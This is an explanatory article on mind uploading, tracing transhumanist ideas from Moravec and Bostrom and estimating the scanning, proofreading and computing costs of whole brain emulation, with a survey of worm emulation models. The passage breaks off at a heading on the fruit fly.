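# Uploading Human Minds and Raising Them to Superintelligence: Feasibility, Timing and Consequences

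## What did transhumanists mean by uploading humanity into superintelligence?

Mind uploading is the transfer or copying of a person's mind from a biological brain to a computer, and a mind running there is called an upload. No one has yet been uploaded. Around 2000, members of a small international movement, the transhumanists, discussed a future in which uploading would become ordinary. Machines would scan the fine structure of people's brains, computers would run the resulting minds, and those minds would keep improving until billions of people had become superintelligent, with intellects that greatly exceeded human performance in virtually all fields.

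In version 2.1 of *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism as a movement whose members believe people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with widely available technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. Uploading was one of several technologies the FAQ discussed, along with genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology (building things to atomic specification) and cryonics (storing legally dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them).

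The prospect of uploading humanity into superintelligence rests on four claims:

- A computer can run a working copy of one particular human brain, memories and character included.
- The copy is the same person as the original, so the person survives the procedure.
- Someone, perhaps the upload itself, can improve the copy until it is superintelligent.
- Society can do all of this for billions of people.

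A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might grant that a computer could run a flawless copy of a mind and still think that the original person had died on the operating table. A procedure that worked on one volunteer at enormous cost would show little about whether billions of people could be uploaded.

### What there is to copy

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when it gets enough input. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength, and a single neuron may connect with thousands of others. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers currently make connectomes from dead tissue, which they fix chemically, slice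 or expand, and image under a microscope. This is called destructive scanning because it destroys the brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares a scan of the connectome to the weights of an artificial neural network, the stored numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Even a perfect scan is useless without a model of how neurons compute and how their behaviour changes over time. That model includes the update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience. Without them, an upload could not learn or form lasting new memories.

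Combining a scan with the right rules would produce a whole brain emulation, a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the inner processes that cause them. The report's example is a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information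 to work out the state of the brain behind it, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

Usage is still loose. Schons wrote in the essay that language models are not brain simulators, but accepted in remarks for the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that in a sense they are. Both times, Schons's point was that these models reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture, as an aircraft flies without feathers.

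The word "emulation" doesn't guarantee quality either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately and count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a human model could qualify with more than eight billion neurons missing. Their report also leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality, which is reasonable because an emulation need not reproduce a particular person. Researchers could build a generic emulation from data on many brains. Uploading requires an individual emulation, which reproduces a particular person, including their memories and character.

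### Moravec's operating room

The most vivid description of uploading predates the organised transhumanist movement. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines a surgeon, "probably a machine", who opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging it. The surgeon writes a program that reproduces the clump's behaviour and feeds it the same inputs. The patient gets a button that switches the rest of the brain between the clump and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind runs on the computer. This method, in which artificial components take over the work of a living brain part by part, is gradual replacement.

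Moravec developed the idea in the book *Mind Children* (1988) and retold the operation in an article adapted from it, *After Life* (1989). In this version, the surgeon works down through the brain layer by layer, and at the end the abandoned body dies. The patient wakes in a new body and finds a control labelled "speed". Turning it from slow to fast makes the patient think a thousand times faster. The patient then starts adjusting their own mind. They make it slower to get bored, because it now has hours to ponder a falling object. They also need more short-term memory for longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory because a month now feels like roughly a century.

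Moravec wanted people to upload so they could keep up with machines. He dreaded a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* presents mind transfer as his solution to the "annoying certainty" that such machines will overtake people in every area, and he considered it a real and highly desirable possibility. But he expected uploads to trade memories and skills freely, leading to what the 1978 essay called "a gradual erosion of individuality" rather than to billions of separate superintelligent people.

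### The Extropians and the Transhumanist FAQ

Much of the later discussion took place by email. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute's Extropians mailing list introduced many people to transhumanist views, and its regulars in the mid-1990s included Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson. In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academically respectable. Bostrom produced the association's FAQ. Several others made major contributions, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

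On 4 August 1998, Bostrom (1998) posted a draft of the FAQ's answer on uploading. He wrote that if a brain's synaptic structure were scanned, a computer could carry out the computations that the brain normally performs. He added that people might regard their identity as preserved if they think their essence is information, meaning their memories, values, attitudes and emotions.

By 2003, Bostrom's account of uploading included more requirements. The scan would probably have to record how effective and how stable each synapse is, and perhaps hormone balances. Neuroscientists would have to supply a working model of every type of neuron, including how it changes as it learns. Bostrom now also described gradual replacement as an alternative to scanning. He reported that many philosophers who had studied the problem thought an upload of your brain would be you, at least under some conditions.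 He conceded that duplicates complicate this view, because if several copies of your mind existed, it would be unclear which of them owned your property and which was married to your spouse.

He listed mostly practical advantages. Uploads would not age or need physical food or housing, and they could keep backup copies, think faster on faster computers and travel at the speed of light as data. Uploading is linked to superintelligence because radical cognitive enhancement would likely be easier in an upload than in an organic brain. He also warned that uploads could copy themselves so quickly that resources would run short unless someone regulated their reproduction.

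The FAQ described the goal as becoming a "posthuman," a being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is no longer unambiguously human. Bostrom wrote that many transhumanists yearned to rise as far above any human genius as humans are above other primates. A posthuman could be an enhanced upload, a wholly artificial intelligence, or a biological human who had accumulated enough smaller improvements. Version 3.0 of the FAQ, on the site *What is Transhumanism?*, still states that no human can become posthuman at present, and gives this as the primary reason for transhumanists' strong interest in life extension and cryonics.

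The idea of uploading billions of people seems to come more from the movement's politics than from its engineering. In his history, Bostrom described the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement safely available to all persons. This is a commitment to access, with little detail on how anyone would scan eight billion brains. The agenda also allowed for holdouts, people who decline uploading when others accept it. The 2003 FAQ describes a hoped-for future in which individuals may choose to remain unenhanced and others respect that choice.

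### Runaway intelligence

Uploading became entangled with a separate idea, the intelligence explosion. The statistician Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

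In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave the popular name "the Singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. Vinge reasoned that such an intelligence would drive much faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He had first tried the idea in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 (Vinge, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). The start of the 1993 essay lists four routes to the Singularity, which do not include uploading: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

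Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* illustrates the loop with numbers. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then achieves the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the following ones take six months, three months and so on, and the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds two years. Worley therefore defines the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast.

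The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought and that nothing except thought takes time. If each doubling were twice as hard as the one before, a designer who had become twice as fast would still need a full year for it, and the result would be steady exponential growth with no runaway. Manufacturing chips also takes time, which is presumably why Worley brought in nanotechnology. Vinge himself wrote that progress would level off if engineers proved unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware.

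Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked his readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Bostrom adopted the distinction in the FAQ as weak and strong superintelligence. The distinction matters for uploads because Moravec's speed control delivers only the weak form. The strong form might require larger or more densely connected neural networks, or a wholesale reorganisation of the mind. But Bostrom doubted that the line was sharp, since a person who had unlimited time and scrap paper and made no mistakes could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

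### Uploads first or AI first

Transhumanists disagreed about what to expect. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records a September 1998 debate on the Extropians list about whether anyone could understand posthumans at all. Finney began from the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which suggests that any attempt at analysis is hopeless. Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, also took part. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom distinguished abruptness from unpredictability, which people often confused. He argued that a Singularity could be abrupt without being unpredictable, and that the claim of unpredictability needed its own argument. Two years later he reported that some transhumanists thought AI would never bring any very sudden change. Some doubted that uploading would ever be possible, and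 many would decide whether to upload only once they knew the conditions on offer.

The sharpest practical disagreement was over whether uploading or superintelligence should come first. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Much of the discussion around it took place on a new mailing list, SL4, short for "shock level four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about the future. The people Worley called Singularitarians wanted to bring about the Singularity as quickly and safely as possible by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They would work only on technologies that led there, because they expected everything else either to wait for the rapid development that would follow or to become moot. On that plan, nobody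 has to solve uploading first, because a friendly superintelligence could solve it afterwards.

Others saw uploading as a way to create superintelligence. Bostrom listed uploading one human intellect, then accelerating and enhancing it, among the possible solutions to the software problem, along with copying the brain's learning rules and developing AI by other methods. Vinge was writing about human-computer interfaces rather than uploads, but this camp could use his argument that building up from within ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then constructing machines that are all of that. Moravec fits neither camp neatly. The uploading procedure he imagined already relies on a robot surgeon, and he wanted to upload people because he expected machines to get ahead of them.

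These groups overlapped a good deal. Yudkowsky helped edit version 2.0 of the Transhumanist FAQ. Worley advised newcomers to read the Transhumanist FAQ before his own and to take remaining questions to the Extropians or SL4.

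## How would a human brain be turned into a running program?

The usual plan is to scan a brain destructively, in enough detail to show single synapses, and then use software to rebuild the wiring and run it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out this plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and researchers still follow its outline. They focused on destructive scanning because laboratories could already do it on a small scale, while nobody could scan a living brain at that resolution.

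Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also explains why emulation might work before neuroscientists understand the mind. An emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they interact. It doesn't need a theory of how those parts produce thought, just as a person can copy and run a program without knowing how it works. But Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that researchers would still have to understand enough to know which details to record and to notice when a model was going wrong.

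### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The first step is fixation, which preserves the brain's structure. In animal work, technicians flush chemicals such as formaldehyde through the brain at the time of death and then remove it. Next they cut it, because chemicals soak in slowly and microscopes accept only small samples. Slabs about 1 mm thick have given reliable results, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. A human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is equivalent to about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre.

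The images have to be sharp enough to show axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) as thin as about 50 nanometres (nm) and the 20 to 30 nm gap between two cells at a synapse, so researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nm on a side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 250 nm.

Electron microscopes avoid this limit by using electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and typically slice it into sections 30 to 100 nm thick, so a millimetre of brain becomes tens of thousands of sections. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. They peak at 3.6 billion voxels per second, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to 100 to 200 million.

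Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians embed it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue chemically so that it will stretch, and add water, which swells the gel and carries the molecules apart. LICONN, a recent version designed for tracing neurons, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction, or roughly 4,000-fold in volume. A standard light microscope then has an effective resolution of about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth. A whole human brain expanded this much would occupy about five cubic metres.

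Electron microscopy produces greyscale outlines, with little information about which receptors a synapse has or which chemical it releases, both of which affect what the synapse does. Expanded tissue can also be stained with fluorescent antibodies, each of which marks a chosen protein. The LICONN team used these labels to distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. They also located gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that are hard to find with electron microscopy alone. Another group has labelled more than 20 proteins in one sample, but only by staining and imaging it repeatedly.

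### How long would one scan take?

At 10 nm per voxel, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. One electron microscope running day and night at 200 million voxels per second would need:

1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

A project would need about 38,000 microscopes to finish in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion.

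LICONN is slower so far. Its demonstration imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to scan a human brain. But the demonstration used a slow, standard microscope. ExA-SPIM, a faster light microscope, records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. If someone could image LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed, one microscope would need about 16,000 years. Finishing in one year would then require about 16,000 microscopes, at a total cost of $3 billion to $4 billion.

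Nobody has built that combination, and 16,000 microscope-years is probably optimistic. ExA-SPIM resolves about 250 nm sideways in tissue expanded fourfold. Sixteenfold expansion would bring that to about 60 nm, still three times coarser than LICONN. Engineers are working on a sharper lens, but better resolution means more voxels to record. Each extra round of staining also means imaging the whole brain again, so five rounds would take 80,000 microscope-years. Expansion might still be faster than electron microscopy, but by much less than twelvefold.

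The images would take up about 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes at two bytes per voxel, or around 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression software has shrunk electron microscope images by up to 128-fold without spoiling later tracing. At that ratio, the images of one brain would take up about 19 exabytes (1.9 × 10¹⁹ bytes), enough to fill several large data centres. The finished wiring map would be only a few petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), nearly a million times smaller than the raw images. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough raw data from early scans after tracing to show the insides of cells, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

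### Tracing and proofreading

Software first lines up neighbouring images and then works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. It can break one neuron into pieces (a split error) or join two together (a merge error). Even rare mistakes matter because an axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nm apart, so people then look for these errors and correct them.

In the largest sample of human cortex so far, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. The true average could be higher or lower. A mouse neuron with a long, branching axon can take 40 hours, but about 69 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so most of them are presumably small and quicker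 to check.

PATHFINDER, Google Research's tracing system, generates many possible ways of joining neuron fragments, and a neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons scores how plausible each resulting shape is. On high-quality images, it increased proofreading throughput 84-fold, which would cut the proofreading for a human brain from 300 billion hours to about 3.6 billion. Schons also gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, at which a human brain would take about 18 billion hours. At $10 an hour, the price of outsourced proofreading, the work would cost $36 billion to $180 billion. A human scan therefore needs almost fully automatic proofreading, which many experts expect fairly soon.

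The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into living neurons. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins, which works as a barcode that researchers read with several rounds of antibody staining. If a piece of axon disappears into a damaged section, software can match the barcode on the other side. In a small volume of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate and matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

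Eighteen markers, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. That is far too few to give every human neuron its own barcode, but position also helps to distinguish neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, only about 10 million human neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Getting the genes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches just 5% to 20% of brain cells. Living neurons have to make the proteins, so a person would need this gene therapy before death, and it couldn't help with a brain that was already preserved.

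Extrapolating from current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, even if software took over proofreading. In the same essay, Schons optimistically suggests tens of billions of dollars for a complete first human emulation, but adds that it could easily cost ten times as much. The optimistic figure presumably assumes cheaper scanning.

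### Setting the neurons in motion

A wiring map does nothing until each neuron has an equation. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest, treats the cell membrane as a leaky store of electric charge:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the program resets u. Suppose a steady input would eventually raise the voltage 20 millivolts above rest, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and τ is 20 milliseconds. Starting from rest, the neuron reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5) ≈ 28 milliseconds, so it fires about 36 times a second. An input that could raise the voltage by only 14 millivolts would never make the neuron fire.

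The connectome comes in through the current. For neuron i:

I_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij · s_j(t)

The weight w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and is zero if there is no synapse. s_j(t) stands for the brief pulses that neuron j's spikes produce. The computer advances every neuron's state by a tenth of a millisecond and delivers the new spikes. It does this 10,000 times for each simulated second.

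The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model replaces the fixed threshold with the ion channels that produce the spike:

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

V is again the membrane voltage, and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g sets how easily a current can flow, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n track how far the channels are open, and each has its own equation. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, so that a branch can have a different voltage from the cell body. All this takes hundreds to more than a thousand arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for the simple model. Modellers can add detail to synapses too. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each synapse has a supply of transmitter that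 runs down with use and then recovers.

The hard part is setting the model's parameters. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of them, and detailed ones often have millions. In small animals, researchers can tune the parameters until the model matches recordings of real activity. In people, one of the best probes has recorded about 100 neurons at a time during surgery, so nearly all the parameters would have to come from the scan. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex, but strength is only one kind of parameter. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. They propose learning the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains.

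A model that matches recordings of brain activity can still be wrong, because quite different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow down the settings by switching neurons on or off in a living animal and watching how others respond, but they can't do this with a preserved human brain. The rules for learning and lasting memory are even harder to work out.

### How much detail is enough?

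Sandberg and Bostrom's case for whole brain emulation depends on what they call scale separation, which means that a system's behaviour at some scale doesn't depend on the details at smaller scales. A computer's logic has this property, so an emulator can copy the bits and ignore the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect.

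The roadmap's method was to list possible levels of detail, estimate the number of items in a human brain at each level, and multiply by the storage and calculation that each item needs. Its authors could then compare the totals with trends in computer prices. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to the one before. Their memory estimates, in terabytes (thousandths of a petabyte), were:

| Level | What the model includes | Number of items | Memory (terabytes) |
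|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules of thought | 100–1,000? | No estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 10⁷ | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 50 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁵ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 10⁷ |
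| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Positions of complexes within cells | 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | About 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer | No estimate |

The processing estimates were just as spread out, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. In an informal poll of the small group of experts invited to the workshop, most thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two suspected that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. No experiment has since settled which level is needed. Even within levels 4 to 6, the memory estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

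The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues estimates the computing requirements of two models, which they describe as simplified reference points. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with Tsodyks–Markram synapses, and needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and 2.7 petabytes of memory for a human brain. The roadmap's level 4 needs 8 petabytes, mainly because it assumes 1,000 trillion synapses rather than 170 trillion. Both counts are uncertain, since published estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Both of the report's models omit hormones, non-neuronal cells and long-term learning.

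### Why memory sets the number of chips

The processing figure comes almost entirely from synapses. Each one needs about eight operations per step:

170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 steps ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, so the arithmetic would need roughly 200,000 of them. The H100 has much faster circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, but these don't help because the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Moving the data would take even more chips, about nine million, because reading 16 bytes per synapse at every step means reading 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second, and an H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory.

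Nearly all of that work is wasted, though. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so at most steps no spike reaches a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. This takes about 100 operations per spike instead of thousands of tiny updates. If the program also stores most numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, about 5,000 chips can handle the arithmetic, even with an allowance for learning.

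These tricks do much less for storage. A silent synapse still has a strength, and the program has to keep it ready for the next spike. Learning roughly doubles the information per synapse to 32 bytes, for a total of about 5 petabytes, and the shorter numbers bring that down to perhaps 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 chips

If deleting weak synapses shrank the program to 2 petabytes, it would need 25,000 chips. At 1 petabyte, it would need 12,500. The rounded range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, running one person at normal speed would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

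I doubt the low end is a good target for uploading, because nobody has shown that deleting synapses works in a realistic brain model, and some weak synapses might hold part of what makes a person who they are.

Keeping the learning variables at full precision would raise the total to about 56,000 chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 12,000 of them. Schons similarly estimates 20,000 chips. xAI's Colossus cluster already had 100,000 H100s by the time of the 2025 report, so there is enough hardware to hold one such model. The chips would still have to exchange spikes fast enough to run the model in real time, and slow links between chips have held back large simulations.

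### Giving the emulation a body

The program also needs something to sense and control. A body simulation turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which is good enough for the emulation to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They estimate about 100 trillion operations per second for a body with some 600 muscles, and several hundred trillion for surroundings that would seem real to all the senses. Both are tiny compared with the computation needed to emulate the brain. Simulating eating might need unusually detailed physics, because taste mixes with smell and texture.

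Opinions differ on how closely the new body must match the old one. A person's skills depend on the length and weight of their limbs, and on adaptations in the spinal cord, which a brain scan would miss. Hormones from the rest of the body also affect mood and drives. But people lose limbs, organs and even sight or hearing without losing their core memories. The case for a looser match seems stronger, but it assumes the emulation can adapt. If its learning rules were wrong or missing, it might never get used to a new body.

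### Other proposed routes

Gradual replacement would avoid slicing the brain, but the machinery would be harder to build. Moravec's surgeon would first have to measure how each neuron responds to its inputs. Patch clamping, which seals a fine glass tube onto a single cell, measures this best, but surgeons can't feasibly do it inside an intact, living human brain. While the neighbouring cells are still biological, each neuron's replacement would also have to detect their chemical signals at about 2,000 synapses on average, and release the right chemicals at a similar number of outgoing ones. Neuralink's brain implant has 1,024 electrodes in total, and some of its threads slipped out of place in one patient.

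The operation would also have to be very fast. Replacing one neuron per second would take about 2,700 years, and replacing one of Moravec's 100-neuron clumps per second would take 27 years. Finishing in ten hours would require replacing 2.4 million neurons every second. Moravec's button is also a limited safeguard. A patient who presses it for a few seconds and notices no difference has tested only short-term behaviour, and the replacement might still learn differently over the following months.

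Another idea, which Sandberg and Bostrom attribute to the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, is to send tiny robots into a living brain to measure it from within. From outside the head, functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 mm down, and X-rays strong enough to show fine detail damage the tissue. Robots could get much closer, but they would have to move through extremely narrow spaces, track their positions to within tens of nanometres, and work without overheating or injuring the brain. They would also have to send the data out, and sending 3 petabytes in a day requires about 280 billion bits per second. Nobody has built robots that can do this, and Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible.

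The least invasive proposal is to reconstruct a person from writings, video and brain recordings. As in the diary example, these records would have gaps. Someone who spoke 15,000 words a day for 80 years would produce about 440 million words, or 2.6 gigabytes of text, while the synapse data in an emulation would be roughly a million times larger. Much of that data may be common to all human brains, in which case a generic emulation could supply it and the recordings would only have to add what is individual. That might produce a good imitation, but the gaps in the records would remain.

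Brain recordings have the same weakness at the resolution now available. Researchers at Fudan University built a model with 86 billion simplified neurons and estimated its wiring from MRI scans of one of the team. The scans divided the brain into 3 mm cubes, each big enough to hold about two million neurons. The model's activity had a correlation of 0.75 with real scanner readings across the cortex, even though the connections between individual neurons were guesses.

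## How far has brain emulation got?

Nobody has emulated a whole brain yet, not even a worm's. Researchers have complete wiring maps for a roundworm and a fruit fly, a draft map for a young zebrafish, and maps of small samples of mouse and human brain tissue. They have also built models that reproduce a few behaviours, such as crawling towards food.

### What would count as an emulation?

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it has enough of a brain's workings to count as an emulation. They grade models on seven scales and set the levels required to qualify. The table shows the two ends of each scale and the position of a 2024 fruit fly model, probably the best-tested model of a whole adult brain. Plasticity means that experience changes the brain's connections. Neuromodulation is the action of chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter the responses of many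 neurons at once.

| Scale | Low end | High end | 2024 fruit fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete, with verified synapses | Real wiring of one fly's brain |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About 91% of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
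| Neuron model | Units that don't spike | Neurons with several compartments | Spiking neurons with one compartment |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems | None |
| Timing | No real sense of time | Microseconds | Fast enough for single spikes |

Zanichelli and colleagues want to judge an emulation's accuracy by more than how well it predicts brain activity. A good emulation should also behave properly in a body and react as the animal does when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off. They list further scales for the complexity of behaviour, personality, coping with unfamiliar situations, and learning over seconds, days or years. An upload would have to score near the top of all of these.

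Schons offers a shorter list of essentials: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has them all. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models in 2025, none did well on every dimension, and some dimensions were missing from every model. The models announced in 2026 don't fill those gaps, though the maps have improved a good deal.

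### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons. A team led by John White published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes) for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The map combined sections from five worms, so it matched no single animal. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

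Neural activity is harder to record. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. In 2023 one group recorded about 150 head neurons, roughly half the worm's total, in each of about 60 freely moving worms. Each session lasted 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images per second.

The volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a virtual worm since 2011. Its model can crawl, but as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't react to what its body encounters. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, in which signals also run back to the nervous system. It models 136 neurons, each split into tiny compartments, with 14 types of ion channel. The modellers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the properties of the rest by grouping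 neurons with similar functions. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so software adjusted them until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings.

BAAIWorm's virtual worm has 96 muscles and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs the forward motion, which is some evidence that the wiring contributes to the behaviour. But the model leaves out more than half of the neurons and does little besides this one task. It also cannot learn to seek out a smell that came with food, as a real worm can.

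It also has no neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can travel between neurons without a synapse and seem to matter a lot in worms. Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on individual neurons with light and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths the wiring diagram predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could forecast activity for about 20 time steps, or roughly 14 seconds. If the trend in the data held, forecasting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because they would predict the activity without reproducing the mechanisms that cause it.

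### The fruit fly

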